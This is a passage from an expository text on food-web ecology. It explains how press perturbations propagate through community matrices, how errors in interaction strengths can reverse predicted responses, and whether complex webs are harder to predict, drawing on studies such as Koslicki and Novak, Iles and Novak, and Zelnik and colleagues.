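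Omnivory closes such a circuit. Koslicki and Novak compared a four-species chain with the same chain when the top predator also eats species 2. They added random errors to the interaction strengths without changing their signs. In the chain without omnivory, the errors never reversed a response. With omnivory, they had a 37% chance of reversing at least one of the 16 responses.

One of these reversals affects a species' response to its own press. With the original strengths, adding more of species 1, at the bottom of the web, eventually reduces species 1. If the top predator's gain from species 2 falls from 0.045 to 0.005, the same press increases species 1. Both webs are stable. The original decrease is caused by a positive loop among the other three species. Species 2 feeds the top predator, which reduces species 3, so species 3 eats less of species 2. At the original strengths, this loop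 contributes −0.045 to the determinant of −A for the three species and all other combinations contribute +0.014, so the determinant is negative. With the weaker link, the contributions are −0.005 and +0.013, so it is positive.

The size of a response can be uncertain even when its sign is certain. In the same comparison, the sizes of the chain's responses were more sensitive to errors than those of the omnivory web. A chain may also be the wrong model. Dambacher and colleagues note that models that reduce a food web to a single chain have predicted individual ecosystems poorly, and they cite work that rejected such models after separating the different organisms at each level. Merging all the fish in a lake into two levels removes the conflicting paths from the model, but the fish still interact along them.

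The signs of responses can also be predicted in mutualistic networks, such as plants and their pollinators, but for a different reason. Every link between species is positive or absent, so every path is positive. Giordano and Altafini show that in a stable network of this kind, an upward press on any species never reduces another. If a chain of links connects every species to every other in both directions, all of them increase. Mutual benefits can also cause runaway growth, so stability is not guaranteed. Two mutualists are stable only if the product of their self-regulation strengths exceeds the product of their benefits to each other.

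The result extends to all monotone networks, in which every loop apart from self-regulation is positive. The species in such a network fall into two groups, with positive links within each group and negative links between them. Measuring the second group by its scarcity instead of its abundance makes all the links positive, so the network can be treated as mutualistic. An upward press on one species can then only increase its own group and reduce the other. Two competitors form a monotone network, but three do not, because a loop through all three has three negative links and is therefore negative. A species can then benefit from an increase in one of its competitors, as in Higashi and Nakajima's example.

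A network that contains a predator and its prey is not monotone, because the prey benefits the predator and the predator harms the prey, which makes the loop between them negative. Measuring one of the two by its scarcity reverses both links and leaves the loop negative. Almost every food web contains such pairs, so the theorem for monotone networks rarely applies. The signs of responses can be certain without monotonicity, as in the food chain, but a web with both predation and circuits usually has neither monotonicity nor the chain's structure to make them certain.

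Giordano and Altafini also ask which responses are possible when their signs are not certain. In the plankton model, the positive links alone connect every variable to every other, so some choice of strengths makes all 25 responses positive. For a shore community on Tatoosh Island, Washington, with 110 species and 3,096 interactions, they left out the peregrine falcon and sampled 10,000 ways of dividing the other species into two groups. For each division, some choice of strengths makes a press on any species increase its own group and reduce the other. The same signed graph is therefore compatible with thousands of complete and contradictory sets of responses. These are extreme cases, however. In the division they tested with random strengths, such an outcome appeared only when the positive links, after regrouping, were on average at least eight times as strong as the negative ones.

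### Strengths between known limits

A biologist who doesn't know the exact interaction strengths may still know an interval that contains each one. In *Robustness and resilience of dynamical networks in biology and epidemiology*, Proverbio, Katz and Giordano (2025) distinguish structural properties, which hold for all parameter values, from robust ones, which hold throughout a bounded range. Giordano and Altafini's test of corner values, from the previous section, can show that the sign of a response is robust even when the interaction signs alone don't determine it.

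The test works because no interaction strength appears more than once in any term of a response. If all strengths but one are fixed, the numerator is linear in the remaining one, so its extremes lie at the ends of that strength's interval. Applying this to each strength in turn shows that the extremes occur at the corners, where every strength is at one end of its interval. The test also gives the largest and smallest possible response.

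In the plankton model, variable 2's response to variable 4 depends on seven interaction strengths, which have 128 combinations of lowest and highest values. If the best estimates of all seven are equal, variable 2 certainly increases as long as each estimate is within 17% of the true value. An evenly split response has no such margin when all the strengths are equal, because its cycles cancel exactly.

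The test takes a lot of computation in large webs, and a failure can be hard to interpret because the sign may be reversed at a single extreme corner of the range but agree nearly everywhere else. Giordano and Altafini suggest combining their test with Koslicki and Novak's formulas, which give the probability of a wrong sign when the errors follow a known distribution.

### Objections to counting cycles

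A count gives strong and weak cycles equal weight. Dambacher and colleagues concede that this discards an enormous amount of information. When a web is small enough, they recommend reading the inequality itself instead, such as the limit on variable 4's harm to variable 5 in the plankton model.

Some differences in interaction strength cancel out. Every cycle in a given response contains exactly one interaction from each row of the community matrix, except the row of the pressed species. If all the effects on one species double, including its self-regulation, either every cycle doubles or none changes. A species' abundance multiplies its whole row, so differences in abundance alone do not bias the count. The same holds for the speed at which species grow and die. The documentation of *Loop Analyst*, a software package for the method, lists the assumption that all variables turn over at rates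 within about a factor of ten of each other. Larger differences affect how long the community takes to reach a new equilibrium, but they don't change the direction of the response there if the community remains stable. The count becomes unreliable when interactions are uneven within a row, for example when a predator depends heavily on one prey species and hardly at all on another.

Computing time is another problem. A computer can find the determinant of a large matrix quickly, but for permanents, the work of the best exact methods roughly doubles with each added species. Koslicki and Novak regard the permanent as a serious obstacle in large networks. In a web of ten species that all affect each other, each response has 362,880 cycles. An alternative is to draw the interaction strengths at random many times, invert each matrix and record how often each response is positive. This avoids permanents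 and cycle counts, but the results depend on the distribution chosen for the strengths.

The most serious objection is that the weights quickly fall towards zero as networks become more complex, as they did in simulations cited by Koslicki and Novak. The same happens if the sign of each cycle is random, like a coin toss. Among 10,000 such cycles, one sign typically outnumbers the other by only about 100, which gives a weight of 0.01. A faster computer would not help, because even an exact count would leave the direction of the response uncertain.

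Dambacher and colleagues found low weights in two real food webs. In a model of Narragansett Bay, every weight was below 0.31 and the average was 0.10. In an old-field web with only 36 responses, 32 had a weight of zero and the other four had a weight of 0.10. The old-field web has barely more responses than the plankton model, so size alone cannot explain the difference in their weights. Dambacher and colleagues reply that low weights are a property of these particular systems, and that it is useful to know in advance which predictions to distrust. For a manager of Narragansett Bay, the low weights mean that signs alone will not be enough to make reliable predictions.

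Modellers can raise the weights by merging similar species into one group, especially species with only weak links to the rest of the web. Dambacher and colleagues expect an intermediate level of detail to work best, because merging increases predictability but hides differences within the group. Other remedies require more information, such as rough estimates of interaction strengths or some responses already observed in the field.

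The signs may also be wrong. Loop analysis gives each interaction a constant sign, but Cosme and colleagues point out that some real effects change sign as a species becomes more abundant. Sparse shrubs might shelter seedlings, for example, while dense shrubs shade them out. Biologists may also disagree about whether a link exists at all. They can then analyse several versions of the graph and look for a press whose predicted effects differ between versions. In 1999, Dambacher and colleagues used loop analysis this way to interpret published experiments on snowshoe hares, their food plants and their predators, and to propose an experiment that could rule out some of the competing models.

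## How often do rough estimates of interaction strength give the wrong direction?

Ecologists usually know an interaction's sign and can roughly estimate its strength from body sizes, gut contents and feeding trials, though the estimate may be several times too high or too low. Yodzis (1988), in *The Indeterminacy of Ecological Interactions as Perceived Through Perturbation Experiments*, examined whether such estimates can predict the outcome of a press and concluded that the long-term outcomes remain highly indeterminate.

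### Strengths known to within an order of magnitude

Yodzis supposed that an ecologist knows the size of each direct effect to within an order of magnitude. Many community matrices are compatible with such estimates, and each has its own inverse. A prediction is trustworthy only if it is the same for all of these inverses. Koslicki and Novak trace a line of research back to Yodzis's paper. In this research, modellers keep the structure of a food web fixed, vary the interaction strengths in simulations and see how often the responses change sign.

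In the omnivory web of resource, consumer and predator, the direction of the consumer's response to extra resource depends on four interaction strengths. Suppose that each estimate may be too high or too low by a factor of about 3.2, so that the possible values span one order of magnitude, and that all values are equally likely on a logarithmic scale. This scale is reasonable because strengths in large ecological networks roughly follow a lognormal distribution, according to *Predicting global community properties from uncertain estimates of interaction strengths* (Barabás and Allesina, 2017). If the best estimate of the predator's gain from the resource is 0.1, the consumer is predicted to increase, but it decreases in 37% of the possible cases. If the best estimate is 0.01, the same prediction is wrong in only 2% of cases. The error rate therefore depends on how unequal the two opposed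 paths are, and a single web can contain both responses that are often predicted wrongly and responses that rarely are.

Yodzis also found that order-of-magnitude estimates do not settle which interactions have the largest effects. This matters to a manager who can monitor only a few species and wants to choose those that will change most. In the omnivory web, a press on the resource raises the resource by 0.64 and the predator by 0.49. If the consumer's gain from the resource is 0.6 instead of 0.4, an error of one third, the resource rises by 0.51 and the predator by 0.57, so the predator changes most.

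Attayde and Hansson (2001), in *Press perturbation experiments and the indeterminacy of ecological interactions*, report that Yodzis also doubted the most basic expectation about a press, that adding predators reduces their prey. Results from the nine food webs of Montoya and colleagues support his doubt, because the predator had a positive net effect on its prey in 40% of the predator–prey links. In seven of those webs, the predator's direct effect was weaker, on average, in these links than in the others, and indirect effects can more easily outweigh a weak direct effect. However, the calculation used a single set of estimated interaction strengths for each web, so errors in those estimates could change which links show a positive net effect.

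Attayde and Hansson looked for indeterminacy in an experiment. They hung eight plastic enclosures in the water, each holding about 3 cubic metres of lake water with its plankton, and put three small perch in each of four enclosures. After 14 and 28 days they compared the growth of each plankton group with and without fish. They paired every fish enclosure with every control to get 16 estimates of each effect, and derived a probability distribution from those estimates. They called an effect positive or negative only if at least 90% of the distribution lay on one side of zero.

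Most of the effects failed this criterion. After 14 days, the failures included the two algae with the strongest typical responses, one positive and one negative. Attayde and Hansson warn that a conventional test would show no effect in such cases, even where the fish have strong effects that differ between enclosures. With four enclosures per treatment, though, some of the scatter must be due to chance. The directions became more predictable when Attayde and Hansson combined species into broader groups and when the experiment ran longer.

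Even 28 days was short by Yodzis's standards. He held that short-term observations of a press are no guide to its long-term impact. Attayde and Hansson cite his rule of thumb that a press should last at least twice the generation time of the longest-lived prey species, which would have meant several months for their enclosures.

### When one wrong strength reverses a response

Simulations show how often errors reverse a response, but not which error is to blame. Koslicki and Novak derive an exact condition for the simplest case, in which a single entry of the community matrix is wrong. Let R be the net-effects matrix, −A⁻¹, and suppose that the effect of species l on species k changes by ε. The response of species i to a press on species j then becomes

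R′ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ + ε Rᵢₖ Rₗⱼ / (1 − ε Rₗₖ)

This is the Sherman–Morrison formula, a standard result for updating an inverse after a simple change to the matrix. It holds for errors of any size.

Each factor has an ecological meaning. The press on j changes species l by Rₗⱼ. Because the link from l to k differs by ε, the growth rate of k changes by an extra ε Rₗⱼ, which acts as a press on k. Species i changes by Rᵢₖ per unit of that press. The change in k also affects l, which affects k again through the altered link. The denominator accounts for this repeated feedback, as in Higashi and Nakajima's feedback loops.

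The response reverses if the added term has the opposite sign to Rᵢⱼ and is larger:

ε Rᵢₖ Rₗⱼ / [Rᵢⱼ (1 − ε Rₗₖ)] < −1

The denominator 1 − ε Rₗₖ equals the new determinant of −A divided by the old one, so it is positive if the community is stable both before and after the change. The error at which the response passes through zero is

ε = Rᵢⱼ / (Rᵢⱼ Rₗₖ − Rᵢₖ Rₗⱼ)

The direction of a response is most easily reversed when the response is small, or when l responds strongly to the press and i responds strongly to k. If k is the pressed species or l is the responding one, the formula reduces to R′ᵢⱼ = Rᵢⱼ / (1 − ε Rₗₖ), and the error changes only the size of the response.

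Koslicki and Novak apply the condition to their four-species intraguild predation web, the chain in which the top predator, species 4, also eats species 2. The web's community matrix is as follows.

| | Effect of 1 | Effect of 2 | Effect of 3 | Effect of 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On 1 | −0.237 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| On 2 | 0.1 | −0.015 | −1 | −1 |
| On 3 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.015 | −1 |
| On 4 | 0 | 0.045 | 0.1 | −0.015 |

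The net-effects matrix gives the eventual responses. The paper prints A⁻¹, so all the signs there are the opposite of these.

| | Press on 1 | Press on 2 | Press on 3 | Press on 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Response of 1 | −12.05 | −38.56 | 44.24 | −378.95 |
| Response of 2 | 3.86 | 9.14 | −10.49 | 89.81 |
| Response of 3 | −1.67 | −3.97 | 4.70 | −48.96 |
| Response of 4 | 0.41 | 0.97 | −0.12 | 9.72 |

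Reducing the top predator's gain from species 2 from 0.045 to 0.005 makes ε −0.04. A press on species 1 raises species 2 by 3.86, and the top predator now gains 0.04 × 3.86 = 0.154 less from that rise. This is equivalent to a small press of −0.154 on the predator. Multiplying it by −378.95, the response of species 1 to a press on the predator, gives +58.4. Dividing by the denominator, 1 + 0.04 × 89.81 = 4.59, gives +12.73. The response of species 1 to its own press therefore changes from −12.05 to +0.68.

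The other reversal is in the top predator's response to a press on species 3, which changes from −0.12 to +0.77. Species 3 is food for the top predator, but it also eats species 2, the predator's other food. At the original strengths, the direct path contributes +0.0104 to the numerator and the path through species 2 contributes −0.0107, so they almost cancel.

The response of species 1 changes sign only when the predator's gain from species 2 falls to 0.0132, 71% below its original value. The predator's response to species 3 changes sign at 0.0437, only 3% below the original value, and field studies are unlikely to measure a feeding link that accurately. If this link were the only uncertain one, a manager could rely on the first prediction but would have to treat the second as no more reliable than chance.

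### When stocking a species reduces it

Species 1's response of −12.05 to its own press means that adding one unit of the species per unit of time eventually lowers its abundance by 12.05 units. By the same calculation, harvesting species 1 would make it more abundant, which ecologists call a hydra effect. The −12.05 figure describes a small press, and a large one could take the community far from the equilibrium where the formula applies.

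At first the stocked species becomes more abundant because stocking adds to it directly. The extra food then benefits species 2, and the positive loop through the top predator and species 3 lets species 2 increase further. In the new equilibrium, species 2 is 3.86 units higher and removes 3.86 more units of species 1 per unit of time. Stocking replaces only one of these units. Weaker self-regulation offsets the other 2.86, because species 1 is 12.05 units smaller and so loses 0.237 × 12.05 = 2.86 fewer units to crowding.

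Species 2 can stay abundant with less food because it also loses fewer individuals to species 3. An observer who stopped the experiment during the initial increase would report that stocking works, which illustrates Yodzis's warning about short-term observations.

A response of this kind has the same sign as the determinant of −A for the other three species. If the determinant is negative, those three could not remain at their equilibrium with species 1 held at a fixed density, so the whole community is stable only because species 1 is free to respond.

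### Which links need the best measurements?

To compare the links, Koslicki and Novak assumed that small errors in each strength were more likely than large ones, and excluded errors that changed the sign of the interaction or made the community unstable. An error in the top predator's gain from species 3 reversed 8.1% of the 16 responses on average, and an error in the harm that species 3 does to species 2 reversed 4.8%. The average across all the links and self-effects was 7.14%, or slightly more than one response. This figure is optimistic because it allows for an error in only one strength at a time, while in practice all the strengths are uncertain at once.

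Errors in self-regulation, which is hard to observe, generally reversed more responses than errors in the interactions between species. Errors in how much the top predator gains from its prey also mattered more than errors in how much it harms them. If this holds in other webs, field workers should prioritize measuring how efficiently a top predator turns food into offspring over measuring how fast it eats. Koslicki and Novak leave open whether the result comes from the structure of the web or from the particular interaction strengths they chose.

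The formula suggests that this is partly because an error in a species' growth rate acts like a press on that species, and a press on the top predator has by far the largest effects in the table. Montoya and colleagues found a related pattern in seven of their nine webs, where species with few feeding links had larger net effects on other species than well-connected species did. An error in the growth rate of a poorly connected species would then tend to distort more of the predictions.

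Interaction strengths are hard to obtain, even when it is known which ones matter. Barabás and Allesina note that a community of 100 species with a connectance of 0.1 (a tenth of all possible links present) has 1,000 interactions, far too many to measure one by one. The strengths can instead be estimated together from records of abundance over time, but Aguadé-Gorgorió and Kéfi (2026), in *Emergent coexistence and the limits of reductionism in ecological communities*, point to accumulated evidence that several different interaction matrices can fit the same records equally well. A good fit therefore does not prove that the fitted strengths are the right ones to invert.

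### Why inversion magnifies errors

An eigenvalue of the community matrix is the rate at which one combination of changes in abundance grows or dies away. In a stable community, the real parts of all the eigenvalues are negative. The eigenvalues of the inverse are 1 divided by those of the original matrix, so an eigenvalue close to zero becomes very large, and a small error in it can reverse the sign of the largest term in the inverse. Barabás and Allesina give the example of an eigenvalue estimated at −0.01 per year with an error of 0.02 either way. The true value lies between −0.03 and +0.01, so its inverse is either below −33.3 years or above 100 years.

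The four-species web shows the same effect as the top predator's gain from species 2 increases.

| Predator's gain from species 2 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.045 | 0.05 | 0.055 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| det(−A) | 0.0119 | 0.0084 | 0.0026 | 0.0014 | 0.0003 |
| Response of 1 to its own press | +0.68 | −0.79 | −12.05 | −25.3 | −155 |
| Response of 4 to a press on 3 | +0.77 | +0.67 | −0.12 | −1.04 | −10.1 |

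At a gain of 0.055, one eigenvalue is about −0.016. It reaches zero at 0.0561, where the responses become infinite. At 0.057, the formula gives a response of +213 for species 1, but this number is meaningless because the equilibrium is no longer stable and the community would not settle near it.

A small estimation error can reverse the predicted direction of a response. Suppose the true gain is 0.055 and a field worker estimates it at 0.057. Anyone who inverted the estimated matrix without checking its stability would predict a huge increase where the real community has a huge decrease. Almost every other response would also have the wrong sign, because the determinant that divides them all has changed sign. Modellers can avoid this mistake by discarding unstable matrices. In Barabás and Allesina's example, that excludes positive eigenvalues and leaves the inverse of the eigenvalue below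 −33.3 years, so its sign is certain but its size has no upper limit.

Eigenvalues near zero therefore make the size of a response more uncertain than its direction, as long as the modeller can assume stability. The direction depends on the numerator, whose estimated sign can be wrong when paths with opposing effects nearly cancel.

Barabás and Allesina say that nobody knows for certain whether real communities have eigenvalues near zero, but they offer a heuristic argument that these communities do. Natural communities contain many rare species, and a small disturbance could push some of these to extinction. A community on the verge of losing a species is close to a point where an eigenvalue passes through zero.

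Rarity by itself need not make the directions of responses uncertain, though the argument is plausible. In a Lotka–Volterra community with fixed per-capita effects, halving a species' equilibrium abundance doubles the responses to a given input of that species, but changes none of their signs if the community remains stable. Rarity is a more serious problem for predicting the size of responses. It also makes a press more likely to drive a species to extinction, after which the original matrix no longer applies.

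An eigenvalue near zero also means that the community settles slowly. At −0.01 per year, a disturbance takes about a century to shrink to 37% of its original size. The largest predicted responses may therefore take longer to appear than any experiment lasts. Koslicki and Novak suggest that if the predicted sizes react strongly to small errors, this might serve as an early warning that the community is close to an abrupt change.

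### Sensitivity of sign and sensitivity of size

Koslicki and Novak measure how sensitive the signs and sizes of responses are in both the intraguild predation web and the chain that remains when the top predator does not eat species 2. They let the error in one entry grow without limit while keeping the entry's sign fixed, then average the results over all non-zero entries.

In the web with intraguild predation, 43% of the responses eventually reverse. The average for random matrices of the same size is about 33%, so this web is more fragile than the average random one. No response reverses in the chain, because each has a single path. To measure changes in magnitude, Koslicki and Novak divide the sum of the absolute changes in all 16 responses by the sum of the original absolute responses. This ratio is 3.53 for the chain and 1.63 for the web, so by this measure the chain is more than twice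 as sensitive.

Most of the chain's figure comes from one link, the harm that species 3 does to species 2. That link has a value of about 24, while the other nine entries average 1.2. The web's average also depends heavily on one link, the harm that the top predator does to species 3. Without that link, the average would be about 1.0. Neither figure takes stability into account, and the chain's large value describes a link that has become implausibly strong.

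Errors of a realistic size lead to the opposite ranking. In the chain, the numerator and the determinant are each sums of terms with the same sign, so if one strength is wrong by a factor of two, neither sum can be wrong by more than that. The response can't be either, because any error in the determinant partly offsets the error in the numerator. For example, doubling the harm that species 3 does to species 2 changes the response of species 1 to the top predator from −93 to −180.

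The web has no such protection, because its determinant contains terms of opposite sign that can nearly cancel. Raising the top predator's gain from species 2 by 22%, from 0.045 to 0.055, multiplies species 1's response to its own press by 13 and the predator's response to a press on species 3 by 85.

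## Are more complex food webs harder to predict?

Ecologists expected complex food webs to be the hardest to predict because extra species and links add paths with opposing effects. *Predicting community responses to perturbations in the face of imperfect knowledge* (Novak and five colleagues, 2011) supported this expectation. In 2016, Iles and Novak found that predictions get worse as the number of species grows but better as connectance rises. The two studies differ mainly in the interaction strengths they assumed.

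### One distribution of strengths for every web

The 2011 study used 17 well-documented food webs as well as simulated ones. Field records showed which species ate which but not how strongly they interacted, so the ecologists drew the strengths at random. They treated the resulting net-effects matrix as correct, added errors of up to a factor of ten to the strengths between species, and counted how many responses kept the same direction.

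The study's supplement, *Calculating the weighted-predictions matrix of loop analysis*, also reports how often the signs of the interactions alone predicted the direction of change correctly. Results for six of the webs show how widely this varied. Species that share all their predators and prey are grouped together, because the matrix has no inverse if two species have identical links.

| Food web | Groups | Links | Connectance | Correct directions from signs alone |
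| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Canton Creek | 102 | 696 | 0.07 | 60% |
| Chesapeake Bay | 31 | 67 | 0.07 | 56% |
| Stony Stream | 109 | 827 | 0.07 | 51% |
| Skipwith Pond | 25 | 189 | 0.31 | 50% |
| Grassland | 61 | 97 | 0.03 | 50% |
| El Verde Rainforest | 155 | 1,507 | 0.06 | 50% |

In ten of the 17 webs, loop analysis did no better than guessing, which would be right half the time. The five webs with a success rate of at least 55% all have a connectance of 0.07 or less, but the grassland web shows that a web with few links can still be hard to predict. Canton Creek and Stony Stream are almost identical in size and connectance, yet their success rates differ by nine percentage points, so the arrangement of the links must matter too. When interaction strengths were known to within an order of magnitude, the share of species connected to only one or two others explained 93% of the variation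 between webs in how well predictions did under the most favourable draws of strengths.

In the simulated webs, the need for precise measurements became severe at about 25 interactions between species. A web of ten species with an average of two or three prey each has about that many, and all 17 real webs have more. Poor estimates of interaction strength still gave better predictions on average than loop analysis, which uses only the signs of interactions. However, the two methods' success rates were strongly correlated across the real webs (r² = 0.95), so rough estimates usually predicted poorly in the same webs where loop analysis did.

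Measuring the strongest links accurately slowed the decline, while accurately measuring only the weakest hardly helped. But Iles and Novak report that even perfect knowledge of the strongest half brought no substantial improvement when the other estimates were poor.

The 2011 study repeated its calculations with other assumptions about self-regulation, how efficiently predators convert food, and the distribution of interaction strengths, but even its skewed distributions were fairly narrow. In the main one, the median strength is about a sixth of the maximum, and only 4% of strengths are less than a hundredth of it. In the most skewed alternative, the median is still a ninth of the maximum. The distribution also stayed the same however many species or links a web had.

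### Strengths that follow from body size

Iles and Novak let interaction strengths depend on the web. They first generated 5,000 webs with the niche model, which places species along a line and gives each consumer a range of that line to feed on. Wider ranges produce higher connectance. The webs started with 10 to 60 species and a connectance between 0.05 and 0.35.

They then assigned body masses using measured ratios of consumer mass to food mass. A typical first-level consumer weighed about 4.5 times as much as its food, and a typical predator above that level weighed about 540 times as much as its prey, though both ratios varied widely. Body mass determined metabolic rate. An animal 10,000 times heavier than another of the same type burns energy at a tenth of the rate per gram, and its maximum feeding rate per gram is also a tenth as high.

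Next, they simulated each community for 3,000 time steps. If at least 80% of the species survived, they removed the extinct ones and repeated the simulation until no more species died out. From the final abundances they calculated the community matrix and the true responses. They then added errors to the matrix, making each entry too high or too low with equal probability. The maximum error ranged from a factor of 1 (no error) to a factor of 10. For each web and each error level they drew 1,000 sets of errors and recorded the share of responses that kept their sign.

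Predictability fell as errors grew and was lower in larger webs, as in the 2011 study. At a given size, however, better-connected webs were more predictable, and this advantage was greatest in the largest webs (36 to 60 species). Average success was lowest in large webs with few links, where it was only slightly above the 50% expected by chance.

Knowing the strongest interactions also improved predictions much more than in the 2011 webs, where perfect knowledge of half the interactions had achieved little. When Iles and Novak made only the strongest 5% of interactions exact and left errors of up to a factor of ten in the rest, predictability rose markedly in large, well-connected webs.

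### Many weak links and a few strong ones

In the body-size webs, the distribution of interaction strengths became more skewed as the webs became more complex. The median strength fell by several orders of magnitude relative to the strongest. One reason is that larger webs divide the available energy unevenly among more species. Another is that a consumer with many kinds of prey spreads its feeding over all of them, so most of its links are weak.

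The effect along a path is the product of the strengths of its links, so a path is strong only if every link on it is strong. If one link in ten is strong and the strengths are independent, one in 100 two-link paths and one in 1,000 three-link paths consist entirely of strong links. If half of all links were strong, the shares would be a quarter and an eighth. A skewed distribution, with few strong links and many weak ones, therefore leaves fewer long paths that could match a strong direct effect. Higher connectance also helps prediction because more pairs of species are directly linked.

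Large differences in strength also make a prediction less sensitive to errors. In the omnivory web, the consumer's response to extra resource depends on the ratio between two products of two strengths each. If every strength may be wrong by a factor of ten, the ratio can be wrong by a factor of up to 10,000. When the strengths span many orders of magnitude, some ratios are so large that even an error of that size cannot reverse the sign, and many others are large enough that typical errors do not reverse it. With strengths as similar as those in the 2011 study, ratios that large are rare.

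Iles and Novak used the path-length expansion to test their explanation. Paths of up to five links gave the correct sign for more than 80% of responses. The share of responses with the same sign as the direct effect increased with connectance, so adding longer paths changed fewer signs.

Iles and Novak used a randomisation experiment to separate the effects of interaction strengths from those of web structure. They kept the links and signs of a target web but replaced its interaction strengths with values from other webs, which ranged from small and sparse to large and well connected. They drew each new value from an interaction of the same type, such as a predator's effect on its prey, and kept the two strengths of each predator–prey pair together. All strengths had errors of up to a factor of ten. Predictability increased when the strengths came from more complex webs, whatever the size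 and connectance of the target. Since the target's links did not change, the distribution of strengths must have caused the improvement. The improvement was greatest in well-connected targets, which suggests that the number of direct links also matters.

The experiment does not show how much predictability depends on where the strong links are in a web, because redrawing the interaction strengths scrambles their positions. Position matters at least for stability. James (2015) examined 21 community matrices based on field data and found that stability depended less on the network of links than on how interaction strength varied with a species' position in the food web.

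### Do real webs meet the conditions?

Large real webs tend to have low connectance, and Iles and Novak found large webs with low connectance the hardest to predict. Of the 17 webs in the 2011 study, the seven with more than 80 groups all have a connectance of 0.11 or less, while four of the five with fewer than 35 groups have a connectance of at least 0.17. Nine of the 17 are larger than any web that Iles and Novak simulated.

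Iles and Novak concede their result may therefore have limited relevance. They suggest field workers may miss many weak links in large webs, so the true connectance is higher than it appears. This is plausible, because a predator that eats a prey species once a month will rarely have it in its gut when someone looks. But species joined by such weak links would have little direct effect on each other, so finding the links might raise the measured connectance without improving the predictions much.

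Interaction strengths in real food webs are known to be skewed, but when Iles and Novak wrote, nobody had tested whether the skew increases with complexity. They cite indirect evidence from experiments in 18 food webs on rocky shores, where indirect effects accounted for 22% to 68% of the changes in the communities. Larger webs had more indirect effects, but the combined influence of these effects was no greater, as one would expect if most were weak.

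The nine measured webs of Montoya and colleagues are less encouraging, because indirect effects often outweighed a predator's direct harm to its prey. This tended to happen where the link between predator and prey was weak, which fits the proposed mechanism. Still, strengths based on real data do not guarantee that direct effects prevail. For one of the webs, the Ythan Estuary in Scotland, the strengths also came from body sizes, and a predator 1,000 times heavier than its prey had about 95 times the per-capita effect of one that weighed the same as its prey.

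Part of the benefit of connectance depends on how the simulated consumers feed. Their feeding rate levels off when food is plentiful, so a consumer that finds more of one prey eats less of the others. Each prey species therefore benefits directly from the others, an effect called apparent mutualism. These effects appear in the community matrix as direct links between species that do not eat each other. Without saturation, the prey would affect each other only indirectly, through changes in the consumer's numbers.

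Saturation is realistic, but the model also assumes that consumers eat disproportionately little of any scarce prey, have no preferences among their prey, and all reach half their maximum feeding rate at the same density of food. All producers have the same small body mass, so the webs most closely resemble those of open water, where algae are small and grow quickly.

Some important species do not fit the body-size rules. Sea otters, for example, have a much higher metabolic rate than their size would suggest, and they strongly influence kelp forests by eating the sea urchins that damage kelp. Iles and Novak point out that such exceptions may matter most to how a community responds. A model that gave sea otters an average metabolism for their weight would underestimate one of the strongest links in the web.

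Like the formula, the simulations assume a small press near equilibrium. Iles and Novak averaged each species' abundance over the last 200 time steps, which would not give a true equilibrium if the community was still fluctuating.

If complexity helps prediction, losing species should make ecosystems less predictable, as Iles and Novak conclude. Rockow (2021), in *The Predictability of Qualitative Food Web Dynamics in Response to Extinction*, tested the effect of losing or gaining a species in a simulated web of ten species, also with interaction strengths based on body size. Removing species generally made responses easier to predict, especially if the lost species had many links. Adding species generally did too, which Rockow suspected might be a result of instability. The study is an undergraduate thesis with a single starting web, so it is not conclusive, but it does not support the idea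 that predictability declines whenever a web loses a species.

### How far do indirect effects spread?

A more recent measure, collectivity (φ), helps explain why the effect of complexity depends on interaction strengths. Zelnik, Galiana and colleagues (2024), in *How collectively integrated are ecological communities?*, ask whether biologists can understand a species' response from its immediate neighbours or must consider the whole community. They divide each direct effect by the affected species' self-regulation, as in Higashi and Nakajima's path-length expansion. Collectivity is the largest absolute value among the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix.

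Collectivity describes how the combined effect of all paths changes with length. If φ is below 1, it eventually shrinks by a factor of φ with each extra link. Zelnik and colleagues call the length at which it becomes negligible the interaction horizon:

horizon = log ε / log φ

where ε is the size below which an effect counts as negligible. With ε = 0.01, the horizon is about 7 links for φ = 0.5 and 44 links for φ = 0.9. At φ = 1 or above it is infinite, and adding up paths of increasing length no longer gives a meaningful answer. The predator and prey from the first section have a collectivity of 1.41, and the omnivory web has one of about 3.4, which is why the path-length expansion failed for both.

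For a web whose links have no special arrangement, a baseline estimate of collectivity is

C = √(p(S − 1)σ²)

where S is the number of species, p is the connectance, and σ² is the mean squared strength of the rescaled links. This is the measure of complexity that Robert May used in 1972 to argue that large random communities are unlikely to be stable. The true value of φ usually lies above C and can never exceed C√(S − 1).

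If five other species directly affect each species, with a rescaled strength of 0.3 per link, the baseline is 0.67. Doubling the number of links at the same strength raises the baseline to 0.95, and indirect effects reach much further. If each link also becomes half as strong, as when consumers spread the same amount of feeding over twice as many prey, the baseline falls to 0.47. The first case resembles the assumption of the 2011 study. The second resembles one of the changes in Iles and Novak's webs, but only partly, because self-regulation also weakened with connectance in those webs. Collectivity falls only if the interactions between species weaken faster than self-regulation does.

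Zelnik and colleagues simulated 5,000 communities, each assembled from a pool of 50 species, with collectivity (φ) ranging from near 0 to about 2. Removing a species mainly affected its direct neighbours when collectivity was low, but changed distant species about as much as neighbours when it was high. After a lasting change in growth rates, the initial trend also predicted the final outcome less well in highly collective communities, so the short experiments Yodzis warned against are most misleading there.

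A food web's structure can move its collectivity far from the baseline. Strict hierarchies greatly reduce collectivity because they contain little feedback. In model food webs where predators eat only smaller species, collectivity was low when predators converted food inefficiently and close to its maximum when they converted it efficiently. Without such strong structure, collectivity can be estimated from average properties of the interactions, so an ecologist could roughly estimate how far effects spread through the community without measuring every link.

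High collectivity does not by itself make the direction of a response uncertain. In a community of one predator and one prey, the size of their eventual effect on each other is proportional to φ/(1 + φ²), which is 0.4 at φ = 0.5, 0.5 at φ = 1 and 0.4 at φ = 2. Beyond φ = 1, a predator that attacks more effectively has a smaller eventual effect on its prey, but the signs of the effects never change. The direction of a response can also be uncertain when collectivity is low, because two short paths with opposite signs can be almost equal in size.

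Collectivity also differs from stability. Unstable communities nearly always have a φ above 1, but stable ones can too, as in the predator-prey example. We can therefore infer little about press responses from evidence about stability in complex webs. Jacquet, Archambault and Gravel (2016) analysed 116 food webs with measured quantities and found no association between stability and species number, connectance or interaction strength. This contradicts the expectation from May's random communities, but it doesn't show how predictable the 116 webs would be under a press.

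### How much detail should a qualitative model include?

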